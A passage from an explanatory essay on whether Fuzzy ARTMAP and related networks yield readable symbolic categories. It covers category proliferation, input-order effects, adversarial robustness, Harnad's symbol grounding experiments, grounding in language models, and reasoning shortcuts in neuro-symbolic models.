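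Those rival methods also weaken the contrast that Grossberg draws with deep learning. *A Framework for Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning* (Shavlik, 1992) had already reviewed several groups' work on the neural-symbolic cycle, including the extraction of rules, so rules were never exclusive to ART. Fuzzy ARTMAP produces them in fewer steps, because each category already has the form of a rule and the engineer only has to tidy it up. The networks in those comparisons were tiny by present standards, so the results don't show how ART would compare with a current model.

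### What the rules take for granted

The diabetes rules, like those in Grossberg's hospital example, are readable because a doctor already understands the features. A rule with the same ranges for the brightness of two pixels would describe the network just as accurately, but no one would learn anything from it. Fuzzy ARTMAP finds useful ranges of the features it receives, but it doesn't discover those features itself and can't give meaning to ones that lack it.

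A Fuzzy ARTMAP category passes three of the five tests. It passes the identity test once training has stopped, and the network's own connections let it pass the tests for reference and causal role. It fails the combination test, and it is only as readable as its features.

### Deep ARTMAP

Researchers are still developing the architecture. In *Deep ARTMAP*, Melton, Brito da Silva and colleagues (2025) link any number of ART modules in a chain to learn hierarchies across different kinds of data. Their example is the word "bird", which goes with pictures of many species, each of which goes with recordings of several songs. Each module receives its own version of the same sample, so here one module would receive the word, the next the picture and the last the recording.

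Training starts with the module at the broad end of the chain. It assigns its version of the sample to a category, which becomes the label for the next module. If the next module's winning category already belongs to a different label, match tracking raises vigilance and the search continues, as in Fuzzy ARTMAP. This process repeats down the chain, producing a tree in which each narrow category belongs to only one broad category, though many can share it.

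This relates categories to each other to some extent, which the simplest ART network can't do. A reader could follow a song category up to a species and from there to "bird". But the relation is always between a subcategory and its class, and it is fixed. A song category can't also belong to a second species or fill a role in a statement about what the bird is doing. "Bird" shaped the song categories during training, but it plays no part in choosing among them when the trained network classifies a new sample. Each module then works on its own version of the sample, and all of them can run at the same time.

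Melton and colleagues present the architecture and its software without experiments, so the paper gives no evidence of how well it performs or whether people find its hierarchies useful. They warn that the choice and order of the transformations that produce each module's input significantly affect the hierarchy, and that users may need several attempts to find a good one. These transformations can be any function, including one that nobody can write down, so a designer could put a deep network in front of each module and have ART categorize its outputs. The categories would still be boxes whose edges could be printed as ranges, but the ranges would be on numbers produced by the deep network. A reader would have to find out what those numbers mean before they could use the rule.

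## Where Fuzzy ARTMAP's categories stop explaining the network

Fuzzy ARTMAP often creates hundreds or thousands of categories when trained on real data, too many for anyone to understand as a list of rules. ART researchers call this category proliferation.

### How noise and overlap multiply the rules

Much of the growth comes from match tracking, the step that raises vigilance after a wrong prediction. In the earlier example, the "short stay" box covers patients aged 20 to 60 with a blood pressure between 110 and 140. If a clerk enters the wrong discharge date for a patient aged 43 with a pressure of 121, so that the record shows a long stay, match tracking rules out the box. Unless a tighter "long stay" category lies close by, the network then creates a new category for this patient alone, which adds the rule "IF age is 43 AND blood pressure is 121, THEN long stay" to the list.

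This describes the network correctly, but a doctor can learn nothing about patients from it. It also has almost no effect, because with α close to 0 the larger box still wins for every input inside it except those practically identical to the clerk's mistake. Gómez-Sánchez, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2002) point out in *μARTMAP* that the network will seldom select a category created for a noisy input, and could do without that category.

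An engineer can't simply switch match tracking off, because some exceptions are real. Patients on a particular drug might all stay long even though they fall inside the "short stay" box, and the first of them looks just like the clerk's mistake. In *MicroARTMAP*, a 2000 conference paper, Gómez Sánchez, Dimitriadis and colleagues tested a variant without match tracking on points from a small square inside a larger one. The variant misclassified 11.86% of the test points, compared with 0.71% for Fuzzy ARTMAP.

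Overlap between classes causes the same problem on a larger scale. If patients of the same age and blood pressure sometimes stay long and sometimes don't, no set of boxes can separate the long stays from the short ones. Fuzzy ARTMAP with fast learning is still trained to classify every training example correctly, so each example on the wrong side of the boundary can add another category.

### Fewer boxes for about the same accuracy

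The same group, based in Valladolid and Cartagena in Spain, designed μARTMAP ("micro-ARTMAP") to tolerate a few mixed categories. For each category it calculates

h = −p Σ qₖ log₂ qₖ

where p is the share of all inputs that fall in the category and qₖ is the share of those inputs with label k. If a category holds 10% of the inputs and they all have one label, h is 0. If they divide equally between two labels, h is 0.1.

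During training, an input that would push a category's h above a limit goes to another category, but vigilance doesn't change. After each pass through the data, the network sums h over all the categories. If the total is too high, it deletes the category that contributes most and presents that category's inputs again at a higher vigilance, so that smaller boxes replace it. This tends to leave a few large boxes, with smaller ones inside them for real exceptions.

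In one of the group's tests, the task is to decide whether a point in a square lies inside a circle that covers half the square's area. The table's results for this test and for the Pima diabetes data come from *Safe-μARTMAP*, by Gómez-Sánchez, Dimitriadis and colleagues. The results for the other tests come from *MicroARTMAP*. All are averages over ten training sets.

| Test | Categories, Fuzzy ARTMAP | Categories, μARTMAP | Error, Fuzzy ARTMAP | Error, μARTMAP |
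|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle in a square | 25.2 | 9.0 | 5.70% | 5.64% |
| Circle with 1% outliers | 37.0 | 19.6 | 7.14% | 7.16% |
| Two overlapping clusters | 21.7 | 7.5 | 4.16% | 4.32% |
| Square in a square | 6.7 | 2.0 | 0.71% | 0.30% |
| Square in a square, with noise | 16.7 | 3.3 | 2.79% | 2.10% |
| Pima diabetes data | 48.3 | 15.1 | 32.08% | 32.03% |

In four of the six tests, μARTMAP did about as well or better with roughly a third of the categories. Carpenter and Tan had pruned their diabetes networks by about the same proportion. In the squares test, noise that typically moved each point by only about 1% of the square's width more than doubled the number of Fuzzy ARTMAP's categories. Gómez-Sánchez and colleagues found the same pattern in 2002 with five overlapping clusters and with increasingly strong noise added to the circle. At the two strongest noise levels, though, they had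 to switch off μARTMAP's own reset step to keep the number of categories down.

The circle is the clearest example of a long list of rules obscuring a simple boundary. Someone could read all 25 rules without noticing that they approximate a circle. No finite number of boxes can reproduce a circle exactly, so μARTMAP's nine boxes are also an approximation.

On the diabetes data, Fuzzy ARTMAP learned 48 rules from 576 patients and was still wrong about a third of the time. Gómez-Sánchez and colleagues note that the better results published by other researchers came from twenty networks voting, so twenty times as many rules contributed to each prediction.

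The group's hardest test in 2002 used capital letters that many people had written on digitising tablets. The researchers trained on 2,106 samples and tested on 2,092 others, counting an answer as correct if either of the network's first two guesses was right. Fuzzy ARTMAP needed about ten rules for each of the 26 letters. μARTMAP needed about four and was slightly less accurate.

People write an A in different ways, so it is reasonable to have more than one rule per letter. But ten rules per letter comes to about 260 rules, or eight training samples for each. With so few samples, a reader would find it hard to tell a common style of writing from one person's mistake. μARTMAP's rules are based on about twenty samples each, so each rule is more likely to describe something many writers do.

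### Boxes in many dimensions

A box records only the lowest and highest value of each feature, so it can't represent which values occur together. Suppose a category includes a 20-year-old patient with a blood pressure of 170 and an 80-year-old with a pressure of 100. Its box also covers an 80-year-old with a pressure of 170, even if no such patient was in the training data. According to *Safe-μARTMAP*, boxes often imply data at their corners in this way, and the network may need more categories to correct its predictions there.

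The corners take up more of the box as the number of features grows. If a class fills a ball that just fits inside its box, the ball takes up 79% of the box with two features, where it is a disc, and 52% with three. With ten features it takes up about 0.25%, so nearly everything the rule covers lies outside the class. Real classes aren't perfect balls, but the letter networks had up to 67 features. Gómez-Sánchez and colleagues tested versions of the circle problem in one to ten dimensions, with 1,000 training points for each, and every network they tried, including their own, did worse as the dimensions increased.

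Gaussian ARTMAP gives each category a bell-shaped curve around a centre, and distributed ARTMAP lets several categories share an input. Both can reduce category proliferation, but the 2002 paper argues that they change the geometry of the categories and so are no use for extracting IF-THEN rules. A bell curve has no edge at which a condition stops being true, and when several categories contribute to a prediction, no single category's ranges explain it.

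The loss for Gaussian ARTMAP may be smaller than that suggests, since a doctor might find "about 40, give or take 10" as easy to read as "between 30 and 50". But to apply the range, a doctor only has to check whether the patient falls within it. Applying the Gaussian description requires calculating how well the patient fits each category and comparing the results.

Gail Carpenter, who helped create both the original network and its distributed version, acknowledges the difficulty in *ART Neural Networks* (Carpenter, 2000). She writes that when one category wins outright, the stored prototypes provide "a transparent set of rules". She then describes a project that used the records of 3,068 emergency patients from six hospitals to predict who needed admission for a heart problem. Each record had 309 variables, and the team had to choose among them and devise a way to estimate how much each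 one mattered.

Carpenter considered an ARTMAP network much easier to interpret than one trained by backpropagation, but she said the large numbers of inputs and category nodes still made rules hard to extract. This project closely resembled Grossberg's hospital example, and its variables included some that doctors use every day, such as age and medical history. So a list of rules can be hard to use even when the reader understands its features.

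### The same patients in a different order

Suppose a network with vigilance 0.6 learns from four patients. Two had short stays, at (0.2, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.3), and two had long stays, at (0.9, 0.9) and (0.6, 0.4). If they arrive in that order, the short-stay box wins by mistake for the last patient, as in the earlier example, and the network ends up with three categories.

If the long-stay patients arrive first, no short-stay box exists yet, so the network can't choose one by mistake. The patient at (0.6, 0.4) joins the one at (0.9, 0.9), and the network ends up with two categories, one for each length of stay.

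The two networks can also make different predictions for a new patient, even though they had the same settings and learned from the same four records. Someone aged 65 with a blood pressure of 140, at (0.65, 0.6), falls inside the two-category network's "long stay" box, so that network predicts a long stay. The three-category network predicts a short stay because its short-stay box has a choice value of 0.893, compared with 0.875 for the nearest long-stay category.

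The order in which the points arrive also helps explain the results for the nested squares. Gómez Sánchez and colleagues say that Fuzzy ARTMAP can solve that problem with two categories if the order is suitable, but it averaged 6.7.

A trained network that has stopped learning still passes the identity test, because the same inputs keep activating the same node. But whether the patient at (0.6, 0.4) had a separate category depended on the order in which the records arrived, which is neither a setting nor a fact about the patients. Passing the test therefore shows only that a category is stable within one network, not that it corresponds to a kind of patient. Two hospitals that trained on the same records couldn't use their category numbers as a shared vocabulary. An engineer could train the network on many orders and trust only the categories that recur, but couldn't identify them from a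 single network's rule list.

The identity test is harder to pass if the network keeps learning, as ART networks are designed to, because a new category can take over some of the inputs that used to activate an older one.

*Towards Initialization-Agnostic Clustering with Iterative Adaptive Resonance Theory* (Qu, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists several attempts to reduce the effects of input order, including one that uses a visualisation technique and another that tracks the quality of the clusters as they form. The paper's own method, IR-ART, deals mainly with the related problem of a badly chosen vigilance setting. It runs fuzzy ART over the whole dataset repeatedly and deletes any category that has fewer members than it had after the previous pass. It then lowers the vigilance of each remaining category by 1% so that the category can absorb more inputs. In tests on 15 datasets, this made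 the results less sensitive to the initial vigilance setting.

Qu and colleagues delete categories that lose members, but this doesn't ensure that a category keeps the same members, because they compare only the number. A category that lost five inputs and gained five others would count as stable. The method also has to process all the data again on every pass, as μARTMAP does, so it loses some of ART's ability to learn from each example as it arrives.

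### Attacks on the network's decisions

An adversarial attack deliberately changes an input so that a network will misclassify it. In *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP*, Cairns, Brito da Silva and colleagues (2026) tested the network on four sets of images: two of handwritten digits, one of letters and one of clothing. Attacks designed around how Fuzzy ARTMAP makes decisions succeeded 89–100% of the time on ordinary versions of the network. Two of the researchers also co-wrote the 2019 survey of ART models, so these findings come from within the field.

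The researchers allowed each pixel to change by between 5% and 35% of the range from black to white, so a person would notice some of the changes. The attacks' success also depended on the images. When pixels could change by up to 30%, the ordinary network still correctly classified 31.7% of the digits it had classified correctly before the attack in MNIST, a standard test set, but only 0.5% in USPS, a smaller set. The study doesn't compare Fuzzy ARTMAP with a deep network of similar accuracy, so it doesn't show that ART is more vulnerable.

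In a current experiment with vigilance at 0.9, the network formed about 56,000 categories from the 60,000 MNIST training images, nearly one for each image. The researchers chose this setting because it gave the best overall resistance to attack, and settings below 0.5 gave poor accuracy. Each image has 784 pixels, so at 0.9 the widths of a category's box can add up to at most 78.4. Two images that differ completely in 79 pixels therefore can't share a category, even if both are plainly a 7. With this much proliferation, the network is close to storing its training data, and a rule amounts to little more than the pixel values of one image.

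Cairns and colleagues then tried adversarial training, a common defence in which the network is trained on altered images with their correct labels. In one version, it learned only from altered images that had fooled it. On USPS, this nearly doubled the number of categories, from 6,058 to 11,434. It also reduced the minimum separation between categories of different classes from 0.036 to 0.008, meaning boxes with different labels were closer together or overlapped more.

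The match score also became misleading. Before this training, altered USPS images had an average match of 0.987 with their winning category and normal images 0.997, so an engineer might have used a low score as a warning. Afterwards the order reversed, with altered images averaging 0.983 and normal ones 0.968. A detector that treated low scores as suspicious fell from 0.72 to 0.38, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. An engineer who knew about the reversal could invert the detector, but one who relied on the score's original meaning would trust altered images more than normal ones. All four averages are well above the vigilance setting of 0.9, so the altered images would normally have passed the network's own check.

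These results can be read favourably. Because every category is an explicit box with a label, the researchers could measure the distance between classes directly and see it collapse during training. They could also see that the meaning of the match score had changed. The network's accuracy alone would not have shown either problem.

But being able to see the boxes didn't prevent the failures. Grossberg criticized deep learning partly because nobody knows whether a network's predictions about related data will be right. Someone reading Fuzzy ARTMAP's winning box for a handwritten 7 could likewise have no idea that a slightly altered copy would activate a category for another digit. The attacks prove that this can be calculated from the weights, but no reader would do the calculation by eye.

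Identifying the problem didn't lead to a fix either. Cairns and colleagues designed a training rule to stop a category from expanding if it would overlap too much with another class. At strict settings, the rule blocked every expansion, and the network did no better than with ordinary adversarial training. At looser settings, it allowed some expansions, and the separation between classes collapsed again. The method with the best overall resistance on all four sets of images trained the network first on moderately altered images and then on more heavily altered ones, using only those that fooled it.

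## Networks that name their categories and build new ones from the names

A Fuzzy ARTMAP network can't combine two of its labels to describe something it has never encountered. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argued that names become symbols only when a system can combine them in this way. He also argued that the names would mean nothing to the system unless they were connected to learned categories.

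### A dictionary with no way out

Harnad asks readers to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in other Chinese words. Each definition leads to more characters to look up, never to the things the words refer to, such as a horse or a river. People who already speak another language might just manage it by drawing on that language and their knowledge of the world, as codebreakers sometimes do to decipher ancient scripts. Someone without a first language would have no chance. Harnad thinks a program that only manipulates symbols is in roughly this position, because it has no way to reach the meanings its symbols have for the people who use it.

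Harnad's proposed solution begins with the difference between discriminating and identifying. A system discriminates two horses when it tells them apart and judges how alike they are, which it can do by comparing copies of its sensory input. It identifies a horse when it gives it the same response as every other horse, and a different response from a mule or a donkey. Copies don't help with identifying, because there are too many and they blend into one another. The system needs a detector for the features that reliably separate horses from everything that resembles them. Harnad suggests that a neural network could learn such detectors from examples and feedback about their names.

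A labelled ART category does roughly this job. But Harnad denies that the detector's output is a symbol, and at first he denies that the name is one either. He calls the names such a network has learned "just an inert taxonomy". The network reliably responds "horse" when a horse is in view, but the response doesn't mean "this is a horse", because nothing in the network corresponds to "this" or "is".

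A category's name becomes a symbol when the system can combine it with other names, by rule, to form descriptions. Suppose a system has learned to detect horses and stripes. If someone tells it that a zebra is a horse with stripes, it could identify a zebra the first time it sees one. The detectors for "horse" and "stripes" would connect the word "zebra" to the world. Harnad thinks the rest of a language could be built from a stock of grounded names and a few logical words such as "not" and "all".

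Harnad's account supports half of Grossberg's claim and contradicts the other half. Learned categories supply what symbols stand for, and symbols without them are ungrounded. But the symbol is the category's name, not the category itself, and the name is a symbol only as part of a system of names, because Harnad holds that no isolated part of a system can be symbolic. On this account, Fuzzy ARTMAP's labels are grounded but aren't yet symbols.

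Harnad adds that grounding is a problem only for models of the mind, not for AI in general. A hospital could use a network's rules even if "long stay" meant nothing to the network, because the doctors know what it means.

### How sorting changes what looks alike

To give many inputs the same name, a network has to treat them as alike. In *Learned Categorical Perception in Neural Nets*, Harnad, Hanson and Lubin (1995) studied how this happens, using twelve lines of increasing length. They first trained networks to reproduce each line at the output after passing it through three hidden units, the units between input and output. They then trained the networks to keep reproducing the lines and also classify each one as short (lines 1–4), medium (5–8) or long (9–12).

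The researchers measured how differently a network represented two lines by the distance between their patterns of activity in the hidden units. Once a network had learned the names, lines in the same category were almost always closer together than before, and lines in different categories were further apart. The changes were largest near the boundaries. Line 4 differs from lines 3 and 5 by the same step, but the network had learned to treat only the difference from line 5 as important. Psychologists call this effect "categorical perception", and people show it too, for example after learning to sort unfamiliar textures.

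Harnad and colleagues traced the effect to how the networks learn. Learning to reproduce the lines moves their twelve patterns as far apart as possible. To name the categories, the network must separate the three groups with planes, so some patterns have to move, and the error signal is strongest for those close to a plane. The same thing happened with all six ways of encoding the lines.

The encoding did matter when the researchers trained the networks to name only the lines at the ends of each category. One network received the lines in a blurred version of the thermometer code that Silver and Mitchell later used for digits, in which a longer line activates more units. It sorted the untrained lines correctly. Another had a separate input unit for each line and failed, because the unit for line 2 has nothing in common with the units for lines 1 and 4. Learning the names let a network extend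 a category to new members only when the input preserved some of the resemblance between members.

The group planned to look for the same effect in ARTMAP. The effect follows from the design of an ART network with a single winner in its upper layer, because all inputs that activate the same node produce identical activity there, and any two nodes are equally different. The networks that sorted lines learned a milder version, in which members of a category become more alike without becoming identical. This milder effect is still enough to pass the identity test.

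### From "horse" and "stripes" to "zebra"

Cangelosi, Greco and Harnad, in *From Robotic Toil to Symbolic Theft* (2000), tested whether a network could learn a category from names alone and then recognise its members in pictures. They call learning from examples and corrections "toil" and learning from a description "theft", because the learner benefits from someone else's toil.

The training set contained 256 pictures of circles, ellipses, squares and rectangles, with each shape in eight sizes and eight positions. Each of the ten networks started with different random weights and had 49 input units for the picture and six for names, one per name. All the input units fed into the same five hidden units, and the output layer also had 49 picture units and six name units. Training had three stages.

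| Stage | Input | Required output | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | A picture | The largest example of the same shape | 10,000 |
| Naming | A picture | The largest example and the shape's name | 2,000 |
| Describing | Two names, such as "circle" and "symmetric" | The same two names | 1,000 |

In the last two stages, the networks also practised reproducing the names they had just learned. Circles and squares counted as "symmetric", and ellipses and rectangles as "asymmetric". An ellipse is symmetric in the ordinary sense, so "as wide as it is tall" would have been a better name for the first group. The networks never saw a picture paired with either new name. For the test, the researchers presented the pictures alone and checked which name units became active. Control networks went through the same training without the naming stage, so "circle" and "square" had no connection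 to any picture when they appeared in the descriptions.

In a second experiment, the networks learned the names "horse", "turtle", "stripes" and "spots" from pictures. They then learned "zebra" from "horse" and "stripes", and "sportoise" from "turtle" and "spots". The test pictures showed a striped horse and a spotted turtle, which the networks had never seen.

| Result for the new names | Full training | Controls |
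|---|---|---|
| Shapes: networks that succeeded | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Shapes: correct responses | 92% | 63% |
| Animals: networks that succeeded | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Animals: correct responses | 83% | 7% |

To succeed, a network had to be right at least half the time for each kind of picture. This is a better measure than the percentage of correct responses, because a network that gives every picture the same answer will always be right about one kind. Six of the ten controls in the shape test had results that fit this pattern, always right about one of the two new names and never about the other. The 7% for animals is also doubtful, because the control networks' individual scores listed in the paper average about 36%. Four of these controls named every zebra correctly and no sportoise. The paper's conclusion still stands, because no control succeeded with both animals.

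The animal experiment is the more convincing of the two. In the shapes experiment, each group had only ten networks, so eight successes against three among the controls could partly be luck. Cangelosi and colleagues also acknowledge that the shapes gave the networks a head start. After the sorting stage, before the networks had learned any names, circles were closer to squares in the hidden units (a distance of 0.82) than to ellipses or rectangles (1.12 for both). The networks therefore had something like the category "symmetric" before anyone described it, which the researchers think is why three controls succeeded.

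The distances also show that the categories of shapes were mostly formed before they were named. Sorting raised the average distance between categories from 0.15 to 1.14, and naming raised it only to 1.16.

Unlike Fuzzy ARTMAP, these networks can recognise a kind of thing from a combination of names they already had. But the names, such as "horse" and "stripes", are simply active at the same time, with no order or roles, so the network couldn't distinguish "the horse chases the turtle" from "the turtle chases the horse". It also had to be trained on each description a thousand times, whereas a child can remember what a zebra is after hearing the description once or twice.

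The names may not count as symbols even by Harnad's own standard. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad holds that words have referents but only propositions, which can be true or false, have meanings. Cangelosi and colleagues treat the pair "circle" and "symmetric" as the proposition that a circle is symmetric. But the network has no unit for "is" and no way to represent that a circle is not symmetric.

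During the test, a picture of a zebra activates the hidden units, and these activate "zebra" directly. "Horse" and "stripes" are separate outputs of the same hidden units and don't influence the answer. In the shape experiment, one network labeled every ellipse "asymmetric" but got "ellipse" right only 12% of the time. Another named every circle correctly but got "symmetric" right for none of them. The description "a horse with stripes" is easy to read, but it records how the network acquired the category and doesn't explain why the network outputs "zebra". Finding out what produces the answer would require changing the hidden units and measuring the effect on the output, which the researchers didn't do.

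The names pass two of the five tests, identity and reference, and partly pass a third, combination. Their causal role is untested, and the readable description doesn't faithfully explain the output.

### Codes that two networks can exchange

*Emergence of Symbols in Neural Networks for Semantic Understanding and Communication* (Chen, Guo and Yu, 2023) applies a similar idea to photographs. It presents SEA-net, a system that makes its own codes for categories instead of receiving names. Each code is a list of 20 numbers. A classifier gives a yes-or-no answer about whether an image belongs to a category. Another part of the system uses the category's code to turn the activity of each unit in the classifier up or down, so that the code for "apple" makes the classifier detect apples.

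The codes started out random. Training alternated between adjusting the network's connections and adjusting the codes, keeping the other fixed each time. On CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 categories, accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.92 depending on the category, where guessing would give 0.5. Similar things tended to get similar codes. The codes for people formed one cluster and those for trees another, though some codes were close because the photographs shared a colour or a background.

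Chen and colleagues then trained the system on 99 categories, froze its connections and searched for a code that would make it recognise the remaining category, using only two images of it and one of each of the others. This worked better than chance for every category, although some, such as bees and keyboards, did noticeably worse than when the connections could change too.

The communication experiment used two systems that had developed their codes separately. The "speaker" was trained on all 100 categories and the "listener" on 99. A third network learned to translate the speaker's codes into the listener's for the 99 categories they shared. The researchers then translated the speaker's code for the missing category and gave it to the listener. They repeated this, leaving out each category in turn, and the listener did well on most of them, although the paper gives no overall accuracy.

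The result shows that the two sets of codes had a similar layout, so a translator could work out where an unfamiliar category belonged. Both systems extracted image features with the same kind of pretrained network, which probably helped. The experiment is weaker evidence about combination than the zebra test, though. Chen and colleagues say that the codes capture "compositional semantic information", but they did not join two codes to make a third. They write that handling sequences of symbols would require adding a module for syntax.

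SEA-net's codes have a clear causal role, because changing a code changes what the system detects. But a person who saw the 20 numbers for "apple" could not say what any one number stood for, though they could compare the numbers with the codes for other fruit.

### Small tasks and chosen names

One objection to all these experiments is that they are small and people did much of the work. In the shape experiment, Cangelosi and colleagues' networks had at most six names, and the experimenters chose all of them. SEA-net produced its own codes, but its categories came from CIFAR-100, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

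Harnad would probably consider the choice of names unimportant. A network could just as well have learned "blip" for circles. *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (Harnad, 2025) calls it "trivial" to learn which word a community uses for a category once one has learned the category itself. The small effect of naming on the distances between shapes supports this view.

The objection that the experimenters chose the categories is harder to dismiss, because their feedback determined which pictures belonged together. Cangelosi and colleagues reply that the world could provide this feedback through the consequences of getting a category wrong, as when an animal mistakes a poisonous mushroom for an edible one and gets sick. Their simulation didn't include such consequences, however. They also admit that the descriptions arrived as a "Deus ex Machina", since in a realistic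 world someone would first have to know that a zebra is a striped horse.

Harnad largely agrees about the size of the tasks. In 1990 he warned of an "irresistible tendency to overinterpret toy task performance", and he wanted any proposed solution to identify and describe things on the scale that people do. Cangelosi and colleagues call their model a "toy". The model shows that a description can ground a new name if the names in the description are already grounded, but not that a whole vocabulary could grow this way.

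### Grounding in language models

Large language models have vocabularies of a realistic size, but they learn mostly from text, which is a lot like the Chinese dictionary. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether small models connect words to scenes when trained only to predict the next word. The models learned from transcripts of conversations with young children that also describe what is going on. Each word had two unrelated tokens, one for descriptions of the scene and one for speech, so the model had to learn that the "book" in the scene goes with the "book" in speech.

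The test compared how well the model predicted a spoken word after a matching scene and after a mismatched one. Wu and colleagues measured this by surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word:

grounding gain = surprisal after a mismatched scene − surprisal after a matching scene

Across 100 common nouns, the gain grew steadily during training in Transformers and in Mamba-2, a newer design, but hardly at all in LSTMs, an older one. How often a noun's two tokens appeared near each other predicted its gain fairly well early in training but less well later, even as the gain kept growing, so the models weren't simply memorising which tokens occur together.

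Wu and colleagues also looked for the mechanism in the model's attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that carry information from one position in the text to another. They found about seven heads, mostly in the middle layers, that carried information from the scene token to the position where the model predicts the spoken word. Switching these heads off raised average surprisal from 4.77 to 5.62, while switching off the same number of random heads left it at 4.76. This intervention, of a kind missing from the zebra experiment, is good evidence that the connection has a causal role.

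It is less clear whether this is grounding in Harnad's sense. The scene in the transcripts is also a string of tokens, and Wu and colleagues accept that the experiment could be about how symbols connect to each other. They therefore repeated it with photographs, which they passed through a vision network trained without text. The effect was smaller but consistent. Neither version tested whether a model could recognise something new from a combination of grounded words.

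Philosophers disagree about what language models need for grounding, that is, for their internal states to refer to things in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that some models already meet the conditions, though they stress that this doesn't require a mind or an understanding of language. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that the right patterns of words occurring together, caused in the right way, could be all the grounding a model needs, but it doesn't work out the proposal in detail. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue instead that language models get around the grounding problem without solving it, because any grounding comes from the people who wrote the text.

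Harnad calls it cheating. He estimates that a learner might need to ground as few as 1,000 words directly to learn all the others from definitions, but he says language models haven't grounded even those. He allows that they can help people who have grounded those words. Someone who knows what horses and stripes are can learn what a zebra is from a chatbot's definition, even if the words mean nothing to the chatbot.

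Harnad now also asks for more than he did in 1990, when he set motor skills aside to concentrate on the senses. In 2025 he wrote that grounding requires the capacity to do things with what words refer to, not just to receive inputs from them and name them. Wu and colleagues' models don't meet this requirement, including the ones that learned from photographs. The networks that Harnad and Cangelosi trained to recognise a zebra don't seem to meet it either, because those networks could only receive pictures and produce shapes and names.

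## Categories with the right label and the wrong meaning

In some networks, engineers name each internal category before training. A hospital's engineers might reserve one unit for "fever" and another for "infection", and make the prediction depend only on units like these. A doctor could then understand the categories from their names, as long as each unit learned to represent what it was named for. Training doesn't always ensure this, even when the network's answers are right.

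### Two designs with names fixed in advance

Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model in 2020. It has two parts, which *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) writes as

ĉ = g(x) and ŷ = f(ĉ)

The encoder g turns an input x, such as a photograph of a bird, into a list ĉ of numbers. Each number stands for one property, or "concept", that the designers have named, such as wing colour. The classifier f then predicts the answer ŷ, here the species, from the list. The classifier is usually a single linear layer, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results, so a reader can see how much each property counted. Some of the training photographs need labels for the properties as well as the species.

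A neural-symbolic predictor also starts with a network that recognises named categories, but it passes them to logical rules that people have written. For example, a driving system might estimate from a dashcam image how likely it is that a red light, a green light or a pedestrian is in view. Its rule is that the car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. DeepProbLog, one of the best-known systems of this type, calculates the probability of each answer by adding up the probabilities of all the combinations of categories that lead to it:

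p(answer | image) = Σ p(combination | image)

Engineers usually train these systems on the final answers alone, because labelling every pedestrian and traffic light is expensive.

Unlike Fuzzy ARTMAP's labels, these categories can serve as conditions in further rules, and an engineer can write new rules for them at any time. In *A Survey on Neural-symbolic Learning Systems*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2021) call such combinations of networks and rules "gray-box" systems, more interpretable than a neural network alone because they can show the steps of their reasoning. But those steps explain the answer only if the category labeled "pedestrian" responds to pedestrians.

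### A network that reads every digit wrongly

Suppose a network sees two handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1, and has to give their XOR, which is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they match. The XOR rule is built in, and the network learns to read the digits from the final answers alone. It could learn to read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0.

| Digits shown | Digits the network reads | XOR of its reading | Correct answer |
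|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network is right about every answer and wrong about every digit. Training can't correct it, because the swap has no effect on the probability of the answer. If a and b are the probabilities that the network gives to the first and second digit being a 1, then

p(XOR is 1) = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b

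Replacing a with 1 − a and b with 1 − b only swaps the two terms. More data wouldn't help either, because the four rows of the table cover every case.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, define a reasoning shortcut as a way of recognising categories that fits the training answers as well as possible but doesn't match the true categories. Their main example is a driving system that mistakes pedestrians for red lights but still stops whenever it should. When it stops for a pedestrian, its explanation would wrongly cite a red light.

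The mistake becomes dangerous when someone uses the same categories with another rule. Marconato and his co-authors imagine an autonomous ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency. If it inherits the faulty categories, it will drive on when there are people in the road. An engineer trying to prove mathematically that a car always stops for pedestrians would have a similar problem, because the proof would rely on the car's "pedestrian" category.

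Changing a category and watching the output wouldn't reveal the swap. If someone forces the "red light" unit on, the car stops, as you'd expect from the unit's name. In the XOR network, flipping either digit's category flips the answer. The swapped categories pass the tests for identity and causal role, and the rules can combine them. They even pass the reference test, because the unit called "1" reliably responds to zeros through the network's own connections. But they aren't readable, because a person who trusts the names will be wrong about every digit.

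### Counting the solutions

Researchers count the shortcuts by listing every way the network could read the true combinations of categories and keeping those that always give the right answer. Two binary digits form four pairs, and the network could read each pair as any of the four, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible readings. To get the XOR right, the network must read (0, 0) and (1, 1) each as one of those two pairs, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) each as one of those two. So 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 readings fit, of which one is correct and 15 are shortcuts.

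The general condition is that

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data

Here g is the true combination, α(g) is what the network reads, and β is the answer that the rules give. When the data contain every combination and M of them lead to the same answer, that answer contributes a factor of Mᴹ to the count. If the rule is "at least one digit is 1", three pairs give yes and one gives no, so 3³ × 1¹ = 27 ways of reading the pairs fit. If the rule gives each pair its own answer, such as 2 × first digit + second digit, only the correct reading fits.

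*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes an XOR shortcut in which the network always reads the first digit as 0. It reads the second as 0 when the two digits are the same and as 1 when they differ. The category called "second digit" therefore already holds the answer, and the XOR rule returns it unchanged. The displayed reasoning is valid logic but plays no real part in solving the problem.

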